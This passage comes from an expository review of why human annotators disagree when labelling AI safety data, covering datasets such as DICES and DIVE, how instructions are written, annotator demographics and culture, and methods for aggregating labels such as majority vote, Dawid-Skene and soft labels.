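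The experts had labelled the paper's example of each pattern as safe. The researchers attributed the disputes over changing the subject and asking questions to unclear policy, but these could equally be disputes over values. An annotator who understood the policy but disagreed with it, believing a chatbot must challenge a racist remark, could give the same label as one who misunderstood it.

The paper does not report how many people followed each pattern. Its total of 43,050 labels includes those from the 19 annotators the DICES team had flagged as unreliable, so carelessness may explain some of the apparent misreading.

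The researchers also fitted one model to the overall majority vote and another to each demographic group's majority vote. Most groups' models contained rules that identified conversations the group considered unsafe but the overall majority considered safe. A classifier trained on the majority labels would not learn those objections. The researchers suggest adding these rules to the majority model, so that it flags anything one of the groups found harmful. But the added rules can only make the model rate an item as less safe, so a group that finds the majority too strict would have no influence, and the combined model would flag harmless text more often.

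Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on AI models to generate and mark concepts. They also say that it shows what annotators disagree about but not why, and they have yet to test whether policy changes based on it improve agreement. The concepts are meant to be neutral facts about the text, yet the list includes "offensive content", "manipulation" and "harm", which already involve a judgement. On WildGuardMix, "offensive content" had the largest weight in both weighted models printed in the paper. The accuracy tests don't cover the individual annotators in DICES, whose models were trained on only 350 conversations. The method is better suited to finding conversations for a policy team to discuss than to diagnosing a particular annotator.

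### Prescriptive and descriptive instructions

Some disagreement depends on whether annotators are applying a policy or giving an opinion. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) argue in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* that dataset builders should deliberately choose between prescriptive instructions, which ask annotators to apply a policy, and descriptive ones, which ask for their opinions. Otherwise the labels won't consistently reflect one policy or clearly show what people believe. The WildGuard instructions have this problem because they combined set headings with annotators' common sense.

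Röttger and colleagues randomly assigned 60 annotators to three groups of 20. Every group labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not hateful.

| Group | Question | Guidance | Average agreement | Fleiss' κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | None | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Prescriptive | "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
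| Control | Same as the prescriptive group | Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

The detailed guidelines raised agreement sharply, but the short definition had no effect. *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers* (Sang and Stanton, 2021) cites a similar result from an experiment by Ross and colleagues, in which annotators saw Twitter's definition of hateful conduct and still reached an alpha of only 0.29.

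Because the assignment was random, the groups probably held similar views about hate speech. The prescriptive group agreed more because its members were applying somebody else's rule. So if agreement rises after a policy team rewrites a rule, it is hard to tell whether annotators had disagreed about the wording or about values they have now set aside.

Prescriptive instructions suit a developer who wants a classifier to enforce one policy. Disagreement then means that an annotator misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines have a gap, and agreement is a useful but imperfect measure of quality. Some gaps will always remain. Facebook's moderators had 300 pages of guidelines, and even detailed legal definitions of hate speech leave room for interpretation.

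Descriptive instructions suit developers who want to learn what people consider harmful, train a model on soft labels, or find out whether users would accept a classifier's decisions. For these uses, a low kappa may mean only that opinions differ. Reducing the answers to a majority vote or asking too few people would defeat the purpose. Röttger and colleagues estimate that a representative picture of opinion on each item takes dozens or even hundreds of annotators from the relevant population.

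#### Judging facts and judging violations

The form of the question affects the answer even when the written rule is fixed. For *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) invented four simple codes: a dress code, a school meal policy, a rule about dogs in apartment buildings and guidelines for online comments. Each code prohibited three features, such as high sugar content in a meal. For each code, they collected 2,000 images or short texts and had 20 people label each item under each of two conditions.

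In the factual condition, people did not see the rule and said only whether each feature was present. The researchers counted an item as a violation if a person reported any of the three. In the other condition, people saw the rule, said whether the item broke it and then marked the features that justified their answer. (The paper calls the factual condition "descriptive", but it did not ask for personal opinions about harm, so this is not Röttger's sense of the word.)

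The factual questions produced more violations for all four codes, although both methods should logically give the same result. The average gap was under 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. A gap remained when the researchers told people in the factual condition about the setting, for example that the clothes were for an office or school. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when deciding whether someone broke a rule, because a wrong accusation could hurt that person.

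Models trained on the factual labels were similarly strict and wrongly reported more violations. This lowered accuracy about as much as corrupting 20–40% of the training labels or discarding 50–95% of the data.

These results may matter for BeaverTails and DICES, where a "yes" to any harm question makes a reply unsafe. Both could contain more "unsafe" labels than if annotators had been asked directly about the whole reply. The effect might be small, since those annotators knew they were judging safety. In the online comments setting, the closest to safety labelling, only 3.5% of items had significantly different labels under the two conditions. Still, a project enforcing a policy can avoid the risk by asking annotators directly whether an item breaks the policy and recording the categories as reasons.

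### Reasons that fixed categories miss

Annotators sometimes object to an item for reasons that the form doesn't cover. In *Just a strange pic*, Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025) studied 1,000 AI-generated images and their prompts from Adversarial Nibbler, a collection of prompts designed to make image generators produce harmful pictures. Each of the 637 annotators judged about 50 images, recording how harmful each one was and whether it was biased, sexually explicit or violent. Annotators could also add comments, and they wrote 5,372.

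Many comments described feelings, most often fear, which was mentioned 233 times. Nearly half of these mentions were about violent images, but the second-largest share was about images marked as not harmful. Annotators can evidently find an image frightening without considering it harmful.

Image quality also affected judgements of safety, although the instructions did not mention it. One annotator thought that a distorted face was "indicative of pain", while another, looking at a different image, dismissed a distorted face as harmless. Their labels would suggest that they disagreed about violence, but they may instead have disagreed about how to interpret rendering faults.

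Some annotators judged the prompt even though the instructions emphasised the image, much as some DICES annotators judged the user. The comments show, as the DICES labels could not, that several people understood the difference and wanted to record both judgements. They wrote, for instance, that the prompt was racist but the picture was fine. A second question on the form would help them more than retraining.

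The prompt could also change the meaning of a picture. For an image generated from "Red paint over man sleeping", 28 annotators chose "violent" and four chose "not harmful". Some pointed out that anyone who saw the picture without the prompt would take the paint for blood. The right label depends on whether the eventual viewer will see the prompt, so the policy has to specify whether they will.

The word "harmful" also doesn't specify who might be harmed. The form had separate questions about harm to the annotator and harm to others, and every demographic group gave higher average ratings to harm to others. Most safety forms have one general question, so one annotator may consider harm to themselves while another considers harm to a child or a trauma survivor.

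Obvious harms could distract annotators from subtler ones. Annotators tended to focus on nudity and overlook stereotypes in the same picture. This is a particular problem for multi-category labelling, where an empty box may mean either that the harm was absent or that the annotator overlooked it because of a more obvious one. Wang and colleagues suggest asking annotators for a primary and a secondary concern.

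The comments are an uneven sample. Only about 17% of the judgements had one, a third of the annotators wrote none, and 90 people wrote more than 20 each. The researchers also could not ask follow-up questions. Wan, Wang and colleagues (2025) nevertheless recommend in *From Noise to Nuance* that projects routinely ask annotators to explain their labels and let them add labels of their own. Oesterling and colleagues warn that people's explanations may be an unreliable guide to how they made a particular decision, but they can still reveal a question that the form should have asked. A pilot round with a comment box could reveal many of these missing questions before the main labelling starts.

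### Sharper rules and disputes over values

One argument for sharper rules is that they make labels more consistent. Röttger's experiment suggests that detailed guidelines can remove most of the contradictions in the labels, and calibration sessions can then correct misreadings that no one foresaw. Another argument is accountability, because people can read a written rule and object to it but cannot inspect the private standards of dozens of annotators.

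Supporters of piloting annotation guidelines sometimes overstate what it achieves. *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026) used about 50 pilot items to find gaps in its guidelines, and then had five people label each item. Only about 1% of items received five different answers, and the paper concluded from this that the remaining disagreement did not come from unclear guidelines. That is weak evidence, because an ambiguous rule usually has two plausible readings and would split five people 3–2 or 4–1.

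The main objection is that a sharper rule settles a dispute over values in favour of whoever writes it. In the case of the DICES chatbot that changed the subject, a developer could add a line to the policy that counts any change of subject as safe. Agreement would probably rise, but annotators who believe that racist remarks need an answer would now be labelling against their own judgement, and the dataset would not record their objection. Calibration sessions can have the same effect if the company's auditors always make the final decision. Röttger and colleagues accept that prescriptive labelling means choosing one belief, and that the choice may ignore minority views if marginalised people have no part in it.

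Hiring experts does not prevent disagreement. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026) describes the disagreement among its expert evaluators as "framework-based and normative". A calibration session could make such experts agree, but only by favouring one professional approach over another.

The objection correctly describes what rule-writing does, but it is not a good argument for vague rules. If the policy doesn't cover changing the subject, the gold label depends on which three annotators receive the item and on a recruitment test that the developer also designed. The outcome still depends on somebody's values, and outsiders have no written rule to challenge.

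A developer can write a precise policy and still find out who disagrees with it by collecting two sets of labels on a sample of items. One group of annotators would apply the policy, and another group from the same pool would give their own opinions. If the annotators applying the policy agree but those giving opinions don't, the rule is clear but contested, and rewriting it for clarity would not help. If only those applying the policy disagree, the wording or the annotators' training is probably at fault. If both groups disagree internally, the developer could ask some of the same annotators to label the items again to see how much of the disagreement comes from carelessness.

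## What a more diverse annotator pool changes

In one DICES conversation, a user suggested looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully replied that it would be there when the user got back. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) reports that 61 of 104 US annotators called the reply unsafe, including 70% of the 23 Black annotators and 36% of the 25 White annotators. A majority of three annotators would call the reply unsafe 78% of the time if they came from a pool that voted like the Black annotators, and 30% of the time if the pool voted like the White annotators.

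Gaps this wide are unusual. Demographic groups differ much less when their ratings are averaged over a whole dataset, and people within any one group often disagree. The effect of a diverse pool therefore depends on the items, the question asked, and how the project recruits annotators and combines their answers.

### Ways to recruit a diverse pool

| Method | Example | What it can show | What it leaves out |
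|---|---|---|---|
| Separate quotas | Early rounds of DICES: gender and country | Whether women and men, or Indian and US annotators, differ on average | Traits without a quota, and some combinations of traits |
| Crossed groups | DIVE: every combination of age, gender and ethnicity | Whether a combination, such as young Black women, differs from the rest | Traits outside the design, such as religion or politics |
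| People whom the content targets | A 2026 study of reclaimed slurs | How members of a community read its language | A settled view for the whole community |
| Local annotators | Pluralis: residents of each country | Local law, taboos and language | The range of opinion in the country |

Quotas balance only the traits they cover. In the first two rounds of DICES, the researchers set quotas for gender and country, and in the third for gender, age and ethnicity. The combined pool had 134 women and 117 men, but education, which had no quota, was less balanced, with 196 members who had a college education and 50 who had stopped at high school.

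Separate quotas can also leave some combinations of traits unrepresented. A pool could be half women and one-fifth South Asian with no South Asian women. To prevent this, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (*Whose View of Safety?*, 2025) crossed two genders, three age groups and five ethnicities to form 30 groups, and recruited 23 to 25 people for each. Wang, Díaz and colleagues studied the written comments on the 1,000 AI-generated images in the resulting dataset, DIVE (Diverse Intersectional Visual Evaluation).

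Each added trait multiplies the number of groups. Splitting each of DIVE's 30 groups by four world regions would make 120 groups, and having 24 people in each would require 2,880 people. DIVE has about 32 labels per image, or about one from each existing group. That is enough to estimate how a group answers on average across many images, but not how it would vote on a particular image.

Another approach is to recruit the people whom the content targets. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (Chance, Pattichis and colleagues, 2026) studied slurs that some Black people, LGBTQ people and women have reclaimed and use among themselves with pride or affection. The researchers recruited through three professional networks, Black in AI, Queer in AI and Women in ML, so the annotators shared an unusual education as well as a community. Recruitment was still difficult. The team wanted 15 people for each slur, but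 only 21 of the 54 who completed the screening form finished the task.

Local annotators mainly contribute knowledge. For Pluralis, Parrish and colleagues wanted people who would recognise that a clock is a bad gift in Chinese-speaking cultures, where the phrase for giving one sounds like the phrase for attending a funeral. Local annotators would also know that Singapore bans e-cigarettes. A large and varied pool of Americans might not know either fact.

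The Pluralis annotator pools are too small and too narrow to show how many people care about a taboo, even when the annotators know it exists. The Indian pool had 12 people, four for each language. All the Hindi and Tamil annotators were Hindu, although religious offence is a prominent theme in the Indian prompts. Nine of the paper's co-authors, eight of them graduate students, labelled the Korean-language items.

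Agreement within these pools varied widely. Krippendorff's alpha was above 0.91 in Bangladesh and Singapore but between about 0.35 and 0.65 in Taiwan, Pakistan and India. In Korea it was above 0.9 for English prompts and about 0.5 for Korean ones. Different people judged the two sets, so the gap may come from the annotators, the language or both.

#### Why projects often recruit a narrower pool

*A Taxonomy of Challenges to Curating Fair Datasets* (2024) reports interviews with people who build datasets. One valued varied backgrounds but pointed out that asking annotators about some personal attributes could be illegal in certain countries. Another struggled to find medical experts to label radiology images, even at $75 or $100 an hour. A project that needs both expertise and diversity has even fewer candidates.

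Privacy limits how a project can use the answers it collects. Homan and colleagues merged four Middle Eastern or North African annotators into an "Other" category so that nobody could identify them. They also combined all ten Indigenous annotators into one group, although these people came from very different communities.

Screening tests like those for WildGuard and BeaverTails can undo some of the benefit of recruiting a diverse pool, because each group's quota then fills with members who already agree with the researchers.

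### How much groups differ

Homan and colleagues analysed about 101,000 overall safety answers from 252 DICES annotators. They used a multilevel model, which predicts each answer from the annotator's traits while allowing for some people being stricter, and some conversations worse, than others. Without those allowances, a few very strict people could make their whole group seem stricter.

Ethnicity alone made little clear difference once the model accounted for the other traits. The model estimated an 89% chance that gender made a difference, but only a 38% chance that the difference was large. Combinations of gender and ethnicity mattered more. East Asian women were an estimated 53.5% less likely than White men to call a conversation unsafe, while South Asian women were more likely than White annotators to do so. An analysis of gender alone would have averaged these opposite patterns.

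Some of the most striking results are based on very few people. As conversations went from benign to extreme, the estimated chance of answering "unsafe" rose from 20% to 53% for Indigenous annotators, of whom there were just ten, but by only 11 percentage points for White annotators. The paper also reports a strong effect of age, but describes its direction inconsistently, so that result is hard to use.

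The model's predictors explained about 30% of the variation in answers, but demographics account for only part of this. The predictors also included the round of data collection, which had the largest effect, and the third round used different and more harmful conversations. Adding the combinations of traits raised the figure only from 28.1% to 29.7%.

#### Agreement within and between groups

A group can have a distinctive view without being stricter or more lenient overall. *GRASP* (2023) introduced a measure of this, the group association index:

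group association index = agreement within the group / agreement between the group and everyone else

If agreement is 0.30 within a group and 0.25 between its members and outsiders, the index is 1.2. A value of 1 means members agree with each other as much as with outsiders. To test whether a higher value could be due to chance, researchers shuffle people between groups many times and count how often the random groups score at least as high.

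Rastogi and colleagues calculated the index for 41 groups in DIVE, including broad ones such as women and combinations such as White women. After they corrected for the number of tests, only three groups had a significant result: Black annotators overall (1.12), Black Millennials (1.30) and Black members of Gen Z (1.39). Black annotators aged 44 and over scored only 1.06. A project that sets a quota for ethnicity but not for age could therefore recruit mainly older people and miss the most distinctive views.

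A group can have a high index even if its members often disagree. Agreement of 0.06 within the group and 0.05 outside it would also give an index of 1.2. Agreement across the whole DIVE pool was only 0.24, so even a distinctive group may contain a lot of disagreement.

#### Effect sizes in DIVE

The DIVE annotators rated each image twice from 0 to 4, once for how harmful they found it themselves and once for how harmful they thought others would find it. The table combines the 2025 comparisons with average scores from an earlier analysis of the data, *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2024). Each probability is the chance that a random member of the first group gives a higher score than a random member of the second, so 0.5 means no difference.

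| Groups compared | Harm to self: probability | Harm to self: average scores | Harm to others: probability | Harm to others: average scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 0.55 | 1.08 and 0.85 | 0.52 | 1.33 and 1.24 |
| Black and White annotators | 0.57 | 1.20 and 0.77 | 0.53 | 1.35 and 1.15 |
| Gen Z and Gen X | 0.503 | 0.97 and 0.96 | 0.502 | 1.28 and 1.27 |

Even the largest gap, between Black and White annotators, is a poor predictor of how any two individuals will differ. The gaps shrank when annotators estimated other people's views instead of giving their own, perhaps because everyone was then trying to estimate the same thing. A form that asks "Would people find this harmful?" may therefore gain less from a diverse pool than one that asks "Do you find this harmful?"

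#### Larger pools and more countries

The toxicity dataset of Kumar and colleagues (2021) has far more annotators but fewer labels per item. It contains 107,620 social media comments with five ratings each, from a total of 17,280 people. According to Homan and colleagues, the Kumar study found that LGBTQ annotators were more likely to call comments toxic, while people who often saw others being targeted were less likely to. The second result concerns experience, which a demographic quota would not capture. Five ratings per comment are enough to estimate these differences across the dataset, but too few to compare groups on a single comment.

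D3CODE, by Davani and colleagues (2024), extends the comparison to 21 countries. About 4,300 annotators judged whether some 4,600 texts were offensive, and each text received roughly 30 labels. The researchers balanced gender and age within each region, so differences between regions are less likely to come from differences in the annotators' gender or age.

In *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) reanalysed D3CODE and seven other datasets. They searched more than 1,000 records and found no others that reported both demographics and some information about country. They assigned each annotator to a cultural zone on a map based on the World Values Survey, which places countries on one scale from traditional to secular values and another from survival to self-expression values.

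They then measured how much of the variation in annotators' general strictness each set of traits explained. An asterisk marks results that were not statistically significant.

| Dataset | What annotators judged | Annotators | Explained by demographics | Explained by cultural zone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIVE | AI-generated images | 636 | 8.9% | 2.6% |
| DICES-990 | Chatbot conversations | 119 | 7.4% | 7.6% |
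| PRISM | Their own chatbot conversations | About 1,300 | 2.7% | 1.4% |
| D3CODE | Offensive text | About 4,300 | 0.8% | 5.2% |
| CREHate | Toxic text | About 1,000 | 5.6% | 0.4%* |
| Severity | Descriptions of harmful topics | About 1,400 | 1.6% | 3.3% |
| CulturalFrames | Stereotypes in AI-generated images | 379 | 4.4%* | 18.4% |
| NLPositionality | Hate speech | 505 | 10.5%* | 1.7%* |

Demographics explained 5.25% on average and cultural zone 5.08%. The cultural zone average depends heavily on CulturalFrames, where annotators from each culture judged a different set of images, so the images may account for part of the difference between cultures. Without that dataset, the average is about 3.2%.

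Cultural zone still improved predictions in six of the eight datasets after the researchers accounted for demographics. One exception was DIVE, whose annotators all lived in the UK or the US, although they had been born in more than ten countries. In D3CODE, the effect of age and gender also varied between zones. The other datasets showed no clear sign of this, but none of them had balanced age and gender within each zone.

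Demographics and cultural zone together account for only about 10% of the variation in strictness. The rest is among people with the same recorded traits. But these percentages describe how strict people are across all items. A group could match everyone else on average and still react very differently to a few items, as happened with the lynching conversation.

#### Items that only one region finds unsafe

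Saakyan and colleagues divided the cultural map into four quadrants and called an item culturally sensitive if the majority in exactly one quadrant would probably consider it unsafe. One example from D3CODE is a post that called the Roman Catholic Church disgusting. All five annotators from countries with traditional, self-expressive values found it offensive, and none of the eight from secular, self-expressive countries did.

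In the four datasets with good coverage, between 10.9% and 13.9% of items were culturally sensitive, meaning that a pool without the relevant quadrant would probably have labelled them safe. This estimate is loose because it requires only that this outcome be more likely than not. Under a stricter threshold, the overall share falls to about 3%. The estimate also counts any rating above "completely safe" on graded scales as unsafe.

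Chance can produce some of these items too. The method accepts quadrants with as few as three votes. Suppose opinion on an item is evenly split within each of two quadrants, so there is no cultural difference, and three people vote in each. The researchers' formula would still count the item as culturally sensitive about 22% of the time. Many items had more votes than this, but evenly divided items remain a problem even in large samples.

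The count also leaves out items that one quadrant considers harmless and the others consider unsafe, even though a classifier trained on those labels would block text that people in that quadrant find acceptable.

### Differences in how people use a scale

Annotators with the same values can give different average scores if they use the rating scale differently. Suppose one annotator rates three images 1, 2 and 3, and another rates them 2, 3 and 4. The second seems stricter, but both put the images in the same order, and they might agree about which ones to remove. The gap of 0.43 points between Black and White annotators in DIVE could partly reflect such differences in how people use the scale.

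*Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025) introduces two measures that compare a group of annotators' scores with a reference label of safe or unsafe. The reference label comes either from annotators trained on a policy or from the rest of the crowd. The first measure is whether each step up the scale makes an "unsafe" reference label more likely. The second is whether the group gives higher scores to items labelled unsafe than to those labelled safe.

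With the policy-trained annotators as the reference, East Asian and Latinx groups in DIVE did worst on the first measure but about as well as other groups on the second. They could separate safe images from unsafe ones, but their scores in between were less informative. For example, as East Asian annotators' most common score rose from 1 to 3, images were not consistently more likely to break the policy. A developer who treated only scores of 3 and 4 as unsafe could misread this group's answers.

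Black annotators did worst on both measures when their scores were compared with those of the rest of the crowd, but not when they were compared with those of the policy-trained annotators. Habits in using the rating scale would not easily explain this difference on their own, because the same scores were used in both comparisons. The difference suggests that Black annotators judged severity differently from the rest of the crowd, in ways that the policy partly reflected.

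In the Kumar dataset, higher scores from LGBTQ annotators and from people who considered religion important were less closely tied to the crowd's judgement. Here too, the measure can't show whether these groups used the numbers differently or saw different harms. Mishra and colleagues recommend inspecting the items involved, and warn against using the measures to exclude groups. They also suggest choosing the most responsive annotators from every group. Responsive annotators are those whose scores follow the chosen reference, so this could narrow the range of views within each group.

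Pluralis avoids some of the difficulty by having annotators judge whether a reply is safe before they rate how severe the problem is. Two annotators who use the severity scale differently can still give the same safety label.

### Differences within groups

Saakyan and colleagues cite Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), who found that individual annotators' behaviour predicted labels better than demographics did, and Davani and colleagues (2024), who found the same for moral values. Saakyan and colleagues still favour recruiting by demographics and culture, because measuring each candidate's values or labelling habits is expensive and hard to do at scale.

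In *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations*, Hettiachchi, Holcombe-James and colleagues (2023) asked 109 crowdworkers to label tweets directed at women in public life. Political leaning, personality, moral integrity and sexist attitudes all affected how often people labelled tweets as hate speech and how well their labels matched the experts' labels. Two women of the same age and ethnicity could differ on all four. The paper also describes a study by Salminen and colleagues with annotators from 50 countries, in which ratings of hatefulness varied between countries but more between individuals.

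*Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues, 2026) found only small associations between annotators' demographics and their labels for election content. In the study, 34 US crowdworkers labelled 1,000 posts for conspiracy, sensationalism, hate speech, speculation and satire. Political ideology had a Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association), of 0.27 for speculation, 0.17 for hate speech and 0.06 for conspiracy.

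The study is too small to settle how much politics matters. Only three annotators were Republicans and only one was very conservative, so an apparent party difference could reflect the habits of one or two people. The statistical tests also treated about 3,000 answers as independent, although they came from 34 people, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

The study of reclaimed slurs shows most clearly that members of the same community can disagree. Members of each community judged whether 100 posts containing a slur against their own group were derogatory, whom the slur targeted, and whether they would want the post reported as hate speech. Agreement (alpha) never exceeded 0.33 on any question for any slur, and it was only 0.17 to 0.20 on whether to report a post written by a community member.

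Chance and colleagues link some of the disagreement to personal history and cultural knowledge. Two people labelled a tweet about wanting "a lemonade moment" differently because one took it as a reference to Beyoncé and the other thought it was nonsense. The task itself probably added to the disagreement, because annotators had no training, saw nothing about a tweet's author and had to imagine that person first as a member of the community and then as an outsider.

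Some of the scores may also be low because most annotators gave the same answer. For posts containing the slur against Black people, alpha was −0.06 when annotators imagined an outsider as the author, possibly because almost everyone would report such posts. With only six to nine annotators per slur, all of these figures are imprecise, but they still give developers good reason not to ask one or two members of a community to speak for it.

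### When diversity changes the labels

Diversity matters most for items whose harm depends on experience or local knowledge. Rastogi and colleagues tested this for DIVE by simulating small panels. They repeatedly drew five ratings from one group and five from everyone else, then counted the images that the group's panel usually called unsafe and the other panel usually called safe. Of the 450 images in the bias category, South Asian, Latinx and Black panels each flagged between 24 and 28 (about 5–6%) that the other panels passed. Age made no large difference for sexual or violent images.

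Those percentages would probably be lower for ordinary images. The team chose images on which earlier annotators had disagreed, and the simulation counted only the images most likely to divide the panels.

A diverse pool can also expose gaps in a policy. In the earlier analysis of DIVE, about a quarter of the images were safe according to most policy-trained annotators but unsafe according to the diverse pool, and the disagreement was greatest for bias. DICES showed the opposite, with experts calling more conversations unsafe than the crowd did, so a diverse pool is not always stricter. DIVE also cannot show how much of the gap comes from diversity, because the policy-trained annotators followed different instructions and the researchers did not know their demographics.

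Diversity probably adds less where the harm is obvious or the rule is detailed. Hettiachchi and colleagues describe a study in which 40 men and 40 women were consistent in judging statements about women, especially the most misogynistic ones. Röttger's experiment showed that detailed prescriptive instructions leave less room for personal views. Local annotators may still be necessary under such instructions, because someone who doesn't recognise a local insult can't apply the rule against it.

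How a project assigns items and merges answers can also limit the effect of a diverse pool. If a group makes up a fifth of the pool and three people judge each item, 51% of items will have nobody from that group, and only about 10% will have a majority from it. If the members of a pool that is 80% White and 20% Black voted on the lynching conversation as the DICES annotators did, three people drawn from it would produce an "unsafe" majority 39% of the time, compared with 30% for an all-White pool. The reply would usually still enter the training data as safe.

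A group's view is unlikely to appear in the data unless the project assigns members of that group to the relevant items and keeps their answers separate. A project can't do this for every group on every item, so it makes sense to start with items about bias, religion and locally sensitive subjects. Homan and colleagues recommend recording annotators' demographics and, when money is short, having each person judge fewer items so that more people can judge each one.

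## Turning several people's labels into training data

After several annotators have judged an item, the project has to turn their answers into training data for a classifier. The method matters most when annotators disagree. In an invented example, a user asks a chatbot for a wedding toast that teases the groom about his faith, and the chatbot writes a joke about how much communion wine he drinks. Annotators A and B, who consider religion important in their lives, mark the reply unsafe. C, D and E, who don't, mark it safe.

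| Method | What the classifier learns from | Result for the toast |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | One label | Safe |
| Unsafe if anyone says so | One label | Unsafe |
| Dawid–Skene model | One label, after weighting annotators by their estimated accuracy | Almost certainly safe or 99% unsafe, depending on how the five answered other items |
| Soft label | The split in the votes | 40% unsafe |
| One output per annotator | Each person's own answers | Unsafe for A and B, safe for C, D and E |
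| Jury learning | Each person's own answers | Safe or unsafe, depending on whose predicted votes the developer counts |
| Item response theory | A severity score that allows for each annotator's strictness | 30% chance that an average annotator would call it unsafe |
| Middle class | A third label | Possibly "controversial" |

### Simple voting rules

Under majority vote, the toast enters the training data labelled as safe. Majority vote suits items with one right answer that annotators occasionally miss. When annotators hold different views, it discards the minority view, as it did with several groups' objections in DICES.

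Majority vote can also produce contradictory labels. Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, point out that two sentences with the same contested phrase may go to different annotators and receive opposite labels. Suppose 40% of the annotator pool would call the toast unsafe, and five new people judge each of two near-identical toasts. The two majority votes will differ 43% of the time. These contradictions act as noise in the classifier's training data, even though every annotator may have been consistent.

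A cautious developer might instead mark an item unsafe if any annotator does. This rule becomes stricter as the number of labels per item grows. If each annotator independently has a 10% chance of flagging a harmless item, at least one of three will flag it 27% of the time, and at least one of five will flag it 41% of the time. With the 60 or more labels per conversation in DICES-990, almost nothing would count as safe. The BeaverTails rule sounds similar, but it combines harm categories rather than different people's labels.

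### The Dawid–Skene model

Dawid and Skene proposed a more elaborate way of merging labels in 1979. Their model assumes that each item has a true label and that each annotator has an error table, which gives the chance of each answer when the item is safe and when it is unsafe. Neither the true labels nor the tables are known, so an algorithm called expectation–maximisation (EM) alternates between estimating the labels and estimating the tables.

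The first step holds the error tables fixed and estimates the label of each item i:

qᵢ(t) = πₜ ∏ⱼ θⱼ(yᵢⱼ | t) / Σₛ πₛ ∏ⱼ θⱼ(yᵢⱼ | s)

Here qᵢ(t) is the probability that the true label is t, πₜ is the share of all items with that label, yᵢⱼ is annotator j's answer, and θⱼ(yᵢⱼ | t) is the chance that j would give that answer if t were the true label. The denominator sums over both possible labels, so the probabilities add up to 1.

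The second step holds those probabilities fixed and re-estimates the tables:

θⱼ(a | t) = (sum of qᵢ(t) over items where j answered a) / (sum of qᵢ(t) over all items j judged)

It also resets πₜ to the average of qᵢ(t) over all items. The algorithm usually starts from the vote shares and repeats the two steps until the estimates converge.

Weighting labels by each annotator's accuracy can correctly reverse a majority vote. Suppose half of all items are unsafe, A and B are right 95% of the time, and C, D and E are right only 60% of the time. If A and B label a toast unsafe and the other three label it safe, the odds that it is unsafe are (0.95/0.05)² × (0.4/0.6)³, or about 107 to 1, a probability of 99%.

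It can also mistake a consistent minority for poor annotators. Suppose the same five people judge 100 items. They all agree that 40 are unsafe and 40 are safe. The other 20 are jokes about religion. A and B label all 20 "unsafe", and the other three people label them all "safe".

| | Chance that the jokes are unsafe | Safe items that A and B each wrongly flag | Unsafe items that C, D and E each miss |
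|---|---|---|---|
| Start, from vote shares | 40% | 23% | 17% |
| After one round | 7% | 32% | 4% |
| After two rounds | 0.03% | 33% | 0.02% |

After two rounds, the model gives the jokes a probability close to 1 of being safe and estimates that A and B each wrongly flag a third of safe items. It treats annotators' mistakes as independent, so the repeated agreement of C, D and E raises their estimated accuracy. If three of the five had objected to the jokes, the model would have rated the other two as the poor annotators. Before using these estimates to dismiss people, a project should check where their supposed errors fall. A's and B's are all on one subject, whereas careless errors would be spread across subjects.

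Most of the evidence that the method improves labels comes from settings that match its assumptions. *Fine-tuning Vision Classifiers On A Budget* (Kumar, Sandler and Varshavskaya, 2024) tested a simplified version that gives each annotator a single accuracy figure, measured beforehand on items with expert labels. The test simulated annotators who were right 60–90% of the time and collected an average of three labels per item. The method left 9.5% of items with the wrong label, compared with 17.9% for majority vote. Part of the gain probably came from which items were labelled again, since each method assigned extra labels to the items where its result was least certain. The simulated annotators also made independent mistakes about a known truth, so the test doesn't measure how the method handles a dispute over values.

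EM can do worse than a majority vote even when annotators make mistakes independently. In *To Aggregate or Not?*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2022) added random errors to a small dataset of German credit records. With three labels per item and 20% of labels wrong, a classifier trained on EM labels was 59% accurate, compared with 69% for one trained on majority-vote labels.

### Soft labels

A soft label records the toast as 40% unsafe and 60% safe. The classifier usually learns from it through a cross-entropy loss, a penalty that training tries to make as small as possible:

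loss = −[s ln p + (1 − s) ln(1 − p)]

Here s is the share of annotators who said "unsafe" and p is the classifier's prediction. For the toast, the loss is lowest when p is 0.4. Under majority vote, s would be 0, and training would push p towards 0, as it would for a harmless cake recipe.

Adding the five answers to the training data as separate entries has the same effect. Two entries pull the prediction up and three pull it down, and their average loss is exactly the formula above. BeaverTails and AIMS keep repeated labels as separate entries, so a developer who trains on either dataset without merging the labels is in effect using soft labels, although items with more labels will have more weight in training.

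On a graded scale, ordinary cross-entropy does not account for how far apart the ratings are. Earth mover's distance does, penalising the classifier more for putting probability on a distant rating than on a neighbouring one. In experiments on predicting disagreement, Zhang and Çöltekin compared several losses for full rating distributions with a simpler method that first reduced each rating to yes or no. The choice made little difference to how well the models ranked items by disagreement. For hate speech, the correlation with the real variance was between 0.445 and 0.454 with the full-distribution losses and 0.435 with the simpler method.

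A soft label shows what share of annotators objected but not who they were. A 40% label could come from religious annotators objecting to a joke about religion or from annotators clicking at random.

### When a majority vote trains a better classifier

Training on every label keeps more information but also keeps every mistake. Wei and colleagues compared the two approaches mathematically, assuming that each item has one true label and that each annotator gets it wrong at random. For two classes, they found that separate labels have the smaller worst-case error bound when

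α / (1 − 1/√η) ≤ √(ln(1/δ) / 2N)

In this formula, α is how much merging lowers the labels' error rate, η measures how much extra information several labels on one item provide, N is the number of items, and δ is the chance that the bound fails.

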